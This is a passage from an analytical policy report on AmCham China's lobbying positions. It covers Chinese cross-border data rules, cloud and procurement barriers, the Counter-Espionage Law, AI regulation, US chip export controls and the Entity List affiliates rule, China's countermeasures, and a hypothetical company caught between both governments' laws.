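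Complaints alone were apparently not enough to change the thresholds. The CAC's July 2022 assessment rules kept the thresholds from the draft it had published for comment nine months earlier, the legal blog Inside Privacy noted. In the next consultation, in September 2023, the CAC proposed exempting companies that expected to export data on fewer than 10,000 people a year, and the final rules raised that limit to 100,000. The retailer with 60,000 customers would not have qualified for the exemption under the draft.

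China's economy had become a more pressing concern by then. In *守得云开见月明*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, linked the draft to downward economic pressure and practical problems with the existing procedures. When the final version appeared, 段, 胡 and colleagues (2024), in *春和景明，波澜不惊*, connected it to policies to make it easier for foreign companies to operate. Hunton likewise thought the CAC was trying to stabilise foreign investment.

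The timing also suggests that Beijing had foreign investors in mind. The CAC adopted the rules on 28 November 2023 but did not release them until almost four months later, just before foreign chief executives gathered in Beijing for the China Development Forum. Geopolitechs suggested that the timing was a welcoming gesture. It also noted that private Chinese companies had complained about the old rules, so foreign lobbying was not the only source of pressure.

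Beijing probably relaxed the rules when it did because it needed investment, and complaints from businesses helped it identify which requirements to relax. AmCham China was one of several groups that complained, and no public evidence links a particular exemption to the chamber.

The chamber continued to seek changes in its 2025 White Paper, which called for pilot schemes to test ways of transferring data and for a clearer definition of sensitive data (AmCham China, 2025). Free-trade zones have since become the main place for such trials. Each zone can publish a "negative list" of data that remains subject to the transfer procedures, and companies in the zone can export other data without following those procedures. Shanghai released its list in February 2025, according to the Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's *《中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）》答记者问*.

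Chen reported that the chamber's 2026 White Paper still called definitions of data security "broad and evolving". The chamber's description of recent progress as "incremental" understates the change for the retailer in the example, which no longer has to follow any of the formal procedures. The word is fairer for a company that handles technical or industrial data and may not know whether some of it counts as important data. In May 2025 the CAC said companies would not face penalties merely for failing to identify important data if their sector had no standards or filing rules and no authority had notified them. But Chambers still called the classification "spotty" in 2026, and expected regulators to treat data on critical minerals and supply-chain chokepoints as important.

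### Cloud services and government procurement

Besides data rules, foreign technology companies face market-access rules that can keep them from selling to customers in China at all. China requires licences for cloud computing and other value-added telecom services, which run on top of basic phone and internet networks. It also limits foreign ownership of many of the companies that provide these services. The 2023 White Paper listed these services and government procurement as areas with market-access barriers.

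At the annual session of China's legislature in March 2026, the premier promised to expand trials that open value-added telecoms to foreign investors. Brunswick, a consultancy and chamber member, described the promise in the chamber's magazine but noted that sceptics saw a gap between such language and reality, especially in sectors close to national priorities. China's new five-year plan puts technological self-reliance at the centre of national strategy. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015, also sought to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

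Chinese procurement rules favour domestic products, so the definition of "domestic" matters. The chamber's 2025 scorecard listed equal treatment in procurement among the issues with little or no progress. In September 2025 China issued a policy document that defined domestic products more clearly. The chamber welcomed the document in its 2026 White Paper but urged officials to give goods that foreign companies make in China equal treatment in practice, according to *U.S. Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (Xu, 2026). The US-China Business Council was more negative, reporting in its 2026 member survey that new procurement rules had intensified localisation requirements. These rules could help companies that already have factories in China and hurt those that import their products.

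### The Counter-Espionage Law

In the spring of 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, which investigates potential business partners. They also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai and searched offices of Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect that July, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests. The raids and the revised law left companies unsure whether ordinary research on a supplier or competitor could get their staff into trouble.

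In its *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025), AmCham China asked Beijing to narrow the law, allow due diligence (background checks before a deal) in line with global standards, and clarify the rules on entry and exit bans. AmCham China's five priorities for 2026 did not mention the law by name, but Chen reported that uncertainty over national security rules remained a widespread concern in that year's White Paper.

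### Algorithms and generative AI

China's overlapping AI requirements include security assessments for algorithms, registration of generative AI models and mandatory labels on AI-generated content, according to the JunHe lawyers. The amended Cybersecurity Law also has a new article that supports AI research and infrastructure and makes training data a regulatory concern. These requirements add to the data-transfer rules. The Atlantic Council (2026) pointed out that a company moving health data abroad for an AI system, for example, must satisfy both.

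AmCham China's formal position on AI is much less developed than its position on data. The ICT chapter of the 2023 White Paper did not list AI among its main topics. In the 2026 edition, the chamber asked Chinese authorities to consult foreign companies more widely when making rules for emerging fields such as AI, Xu reported. It also sought clearer rules on data security and transfers for internet-connected cars. Hart told Caixin Global that Chinese and American companies would probably develop their own AI standards and that agreement was unlikely soon.

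Most of the articles AmCham China publishes and the events it hosts on AI do not represent its formal policy positions. The JunHe and Brunswick articles give those firms' own analysis, and a piece by the technology chief of Freyr Solutions promotes that company's AI products. The ICT forum was also holding events on AI in 2017.

The chamber's public statements on AI are about compliance, consultation and market access. Neither its 2025 and 2026 policy priorities nor Xu's account of the 2026 White Paper covers the safety of AI systems, such as how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities or keep it under human control.

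## Positions on US export controls and China's countermeasures

AmCham China has a more detailed position on trade in AI chips than on AI itself. In its 2023 White Paper, the chamber argued that US export controls reduce American companies' sales without making the United States much safer. This argument is stronger for ordinary components than for the most advanced AI chips. The chamber's later statements are shorter, and they address both governments because China has greatly expanded its own controls.

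### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The rules also covered some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and limited the help Americans could give to some Chinese chip factories.

At the same time, the department changed its policy on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose reliability US officials cannot confirm. Officials check buyers through end-use visits before a sale or after the goods ship, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Under the 2022 policy, a company on the Unverified List moves to the Entity List if officials cannot complete the visit within 60 days. It then needs a licence to receive controlled US goods.

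A Chinese company can miss this deadline through no fault of its own, because it depends on its government to arrange the visit. China suspended all dialogue with Washington on export controls in the second half of 2022. AmCham China reported that the Chinese government began arranging visits after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November.

### The foreign availability argument

The chamber's case in the 2023 White Paper has four premises:

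1. The United States imposed several of its controls alone, so companies elsewhere could still sell to China.
2. Chinese buyers could get many of the controlled items from other countries without a licence, or from Chinese manufacturers. Trade lawyers call this foreign availability.
3. Some controls covered mature technology that China could already produce and that consumer industries needed.
4. Exports to China pay for American companies' research, let them produce at larger scale and keep them familiar with technology abroad.

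The chamber concluded from these premises that American companies would lose business and jobs because of the controls, which would do little for national security. It noted that many listed companies were projecting losses in the billions of dollars. But the chapter does not name any controlled product with an available equivalent, or a foreign company that sells one, so readers cannot check the second premise. The rest of the argument depends on that premise, because a control that the US imposes alone is ineffective only if someone else can supply the product.

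The chamber asked Washington to work with other governments on joint controls, review those that remained unilateral and remove any that did not achieve their purpose. It also wanted officials to talk to Chinese companies before adding them to the Entity List, and to give listed companies clearer guidance on how to get off it. It asked Beijing for prompt end-use visits and clarity on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

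This last request differs between the English and Chinese texts. In the English, it is for Beijing to clarify the concept and "actually" unwind it, while in the Chinese it is for Beijing to clarify the matter and remove American concerns about it. Beijing could meet the Chinese version with a convincing explanation, but would have to abandon a national policy to meet the English one.

### Which premises hold for which products

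The first premise has weakened since the chamber wrote the chapter. Japan and the Netherlands, home to leading makers of chipmaking machines, added their own controls in 2023. The chamber had requested this kind of coordination, though the new controls did not bring back American companies' lost sales.

For AI chips, the main problem is the second premise. In July 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China objected to renewed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) described the H20 as significantly better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing, especially in high-bandwidth memory, which matters for running trained AI models. It also called such chips instrumental to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The committee was arguing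 against the sales, and Chinese chips may have improved since. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 the Commerce Department cited a high risk that traders would illegally divert advanced chips to China through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese buyers would have much less reason to obtain chips this way if they could get equivalents at home.

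The premise about mature technology is more convincing. If Chinese factories already make enough of a component, and make it well enough, refusing to sell it to China mainly benefits Chinese suppliers. Applying this idea in *Escalate or Stabilize?*, published in the chamber's magazine in 2025, John Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, suggested that Washington adjust its semiconductor limits to China's current capabilities. That would require regular evidence about what Chinese companies can make, which the White Paper chapter did not supply.

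| Product | Can China get an equivalent? | How well the chamber's argument holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced AI chips | Few substitutes | Poorly on security, though lost sales are real |
| Older AI chips such as the H20 | Chinese chips exist, but the H20 was better in 2025 | Partly, if China lets companies buy them |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Few substitutes, and allies also have controls | Less well since 2023 |
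| Mature components | Yes, according to the chamber | Well, where someone confirms the equivalent |

Opponents of the controls also argue that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to develop equivalents of the banned products, even if none are available today. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It pointed out that in September 2025, a month after Washington approved H20 sales, China banned its companies from buying Nvidia products. ITIF concluded that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted, a protected market for Chinese chips.

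The same episode weakens the chamber's premise that revenue from China funds American companies' research, since they cannot earn that revenue if Beijing blocks the sales that Washington allows. The episode also suggests that China would pursue its own chips whatever the United States did. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* noted that Chinese policies already aimed at technological self-reliance and restricted foreign companies' market access as Chinese companies became more capable.

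Controls may still have accelerated a policy that predated them. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, the Trump administration argued that selling advanced chips would discourage rivals such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up, an idea that former White House official Matt Pottinger called a "fantasy". The disagreement is partly about timing. Chinese developers may get better domestic chips sooner because of the controls, but until then they have less computing power than they could have bought.

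### Limiting controls to "genuine" security needs

The chamber's recent priorities leave out the claim that the controls do not work. In 2025 AmCham China urged the US and Chinese governments to limit export controls and tariffs to "essential national security interests". Its *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026) repeats the request, with "genuine" in place of "essential", but accepts that both governments have the right to use such measures. The chamber also wants them to consider the cumulative effect of their measures on business.

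These requests are hard to dispute but also hard to apply, because the chamber does not define a genuine security need and each government says its own controls already meet one. The document is also inconsistent about how much the issue matters to members. It calls tariffs, export controls and unpredictable policy their "top concern", but later names slowing growth as their leading challenge.

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chip shows how difficult the standard is to use. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China if Nvidia paid the US government 25% of the proceeds, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The government had asked for 15% for the weaker H20. A formal rule followed in January 2026. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Michael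 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the rule by calling the H200 "suboptimal" and stressing that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips would remain unavailable to China.

Selling older chips while withholding the best ones resembles the narrow targeting that the chamber recommends. But the payment does not reduce the security risk of a sale, and it takes some of the revenue that the chamber wanted companies to spend on research. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. The chamber's 2026 priorities do not mention the H200 or any other chip. Nvidia has a seat on the chamber's board and a financial interest in the sales, but this does not show that the chamber influenced the decision.

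### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed organisations hold at least 50% in total. If one listed company owned 30% of a Chinese manufacturer and another owned 25%, an American exporter would need a licence to supply the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer itself is not listed.

The rule addressed a weakness that let a listed company buy through a subsidiary the government had not named. But it would also cover companies that officials had never individually examined, which moved US policy further from the chamber's 2023 request that officials talk to companies before restricting them.

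The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* makes a more technical objection. It says the Treasury, which uses a similar 50% test for financial sanctions, has a single list and government intelligence about ownership, whereas the Commerce Department's rule combined several lists. In the council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 85% of companies expected a severe or moderate impact if the rule returned. AmCham China's 2026 priorities do not mention the rule, though Larkin mentioned it in the magazine before the department issued it.

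Washington suspended the rule for one year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in Busan. In exchange, China suspended the broad rare earth controls it had announced on 9 October, according to Debevoise's *U.S.-China Tensions* (2026). Businesses wanted the suspension, but there is better evidence that it resulted from this exchange than from their lobbying.

The two governments have since extended the truce by about two months. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension of its rule on affiliates without considering the public comments it had received, which it left for future rulemaking (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its suspensions of several measures (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026; Xinhua, *China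 extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026; People's Daily, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

| Suspended measure | Suspension lasts until |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on trade and new investment by 11 US organisations | About 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on exports of dual-use goods to 16 US organisations | About 10 January 2027 |
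| Chinese ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 27 January 2027 |

The suspensions do not guarantee access to dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), because companies must still apply for licences to send them to the 16 organisations.

The truce has not stopped new US controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to the five countries the department linked to diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule also covers chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Previously, Chinese developers could use chips they could not import by renting computing power abroad.

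China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). That complaint resembles the chamber's request for narrower controls, but neither side necessarily took its position from the other. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Congress may also limit what the two presidents can trade away. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three China-focused export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

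### Investment limits and tariffs

US export controls bar American companies from selling certain technology to Chinese developers, but they did not prevent American investors from financing those developers. In October 2024, the Treasury completed rules to restrict such investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. According to CSIS's *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade*, the rules were meant to keep American money from helping China replace the products that export controls kept it from buying.

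The US-China Business Council responded within days by asking the Treasury Department for more guidance (*USCBC Urges Treasury Department to Provide Further Guidance*, 2024). AmCham China's 2026 priorities refer only in general terms to "trade and investment measures". Many of its members sell goods and services in China instead of buying stakes in Chinese technology companies, which may explain why the subject gets less attention.

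The chamber makes the same request on tariffs as on export controls. Tariffs affect more of its members, but companies have sometimes obtained relief. In the May 2025 flash survey of 112 respondents, 54% of companies in the technology and research group had received exemptions from Chinese tariffs (AmCham China, *Tariffs Pose Rising Challenge to US Companies in China*, 2025). Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said before the Shenzhen meeting that the focus of trade tensions had shifted from tariffs to export controls (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

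### China's own controls

Beijing has built several legal tools since 2020 that it can use against American companies:

- The Unreliable Entity List lets the commerce ministry bar a foreign company from trade with China and new investment there. Grounds for listing include cutting off normal business with Chinese companies.
- The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, brought together rules on licences for sensitive exports and lets China retaliate when another country abuses export controls against it.
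- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies or citizens, who can sue for damages.

In the export control chapter of its 2023 White Paper, the chamber described the Export Control Law and thanked the commerce ministry for publishing draft regulations under it. Its recommendations did not ask Beijing to change China's own controls, which was easier to justify when US restrictions were much broader. Chen reported that by 2026 the chamber was counting rare earth controls and licensing delays among the barriers its members faced. The International Trade Administration has also recorded companies' concerns about China's control list and sanctions law. Its guide cites AmCham China's data when ranking business challenges, so American officials use the survey, but the citation does not show that it changes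 their decisions.

In April 2025, China retaliated against US tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets, cars and chips. Its October rules also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or production technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*. These rules resembled the American ones on foreign goods made with US technology.

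The April controls affected only a few companies in the chamber's flash survey, but 75% said their stocks would run out within three months. The chamber warned against overemphasising rare earths, because they affected so few members. However, a shortage of one material can stop a factory, so the number of companies affected is a poor measure of the damage.

Shortages continued after the truce. The USCBC reported in June 2026 that some rare earths were still "nearly unobtainable" (*US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China*). Three-quarters of the affected companies were looking for new supplies. This supports the argument that export controls push buyers towards substitutes, but it also shows that buyers can go a long time without finding any.

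### When obeying one government angers the other

Suppose an American company makes chip-testing machines in Ohio and has agreed to sell ten to a Chinese customer. It has delivered four when the Commerce Department puts the customer on the Entity List. The machines are subject to US controls, so the company now faces the following problem:

1. It needs a US licence for the remaining six machines. Shipping them without one could lead to fines or prosecution.
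2. It applies for a licence and stops deliveries while it waits. The wait could be long, since companies told the USCBC that they could not reach licensing officers by phone.
3. The customer, still six machines short, can sue in a Chinese court for damages, arguing that the company is carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure.
4. The commerce ministry can investigate the company for cutting off normal business. If it adds the company to the Unreliable Entity List, the company could lose its other Chinese customers too, including those that US law allows it to supply.

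The American penalty is more predictable because the licence requirement applies to every shipment, while the Chinese penalty depends on whether the customer sues or the commerce ministry acts. The ministry did act in February 2025, when it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its unreliable entity list. It had investigated whether the company boycotted cotton from Xinjiang, a region whose products US law largely bars from import.

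The company can reduce the risk by adding a contract clause that pauses deliveries when a government requires a licence. It can also tell the customer that it has applied for a licence instead of cancelling the order. Neither step guarantees protection in China. Mayer Brown's *US China Trade Monthly* (2026) described the two countries' requirements as "at times directly conflicting" and three recent Chinese regulations as a sign of a more assertive approach.

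AmCham China asks both governments not to make companies bear the cost of political tensions, but does not say which law should give way in such a case. In 2023 it proposed holding talks before a company is listed. Talks would help if the customer could resolve Washington's concerns and stay off the list. They would also give the customer time to order the remaining six machines before the restrictions began, so officials have a reason to act without warning.

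If the affiliates rule returns in January 2027, the company will also have to investigate who owns its other Chinese customers. It could then face the same conflict over a customer that neither government has named.
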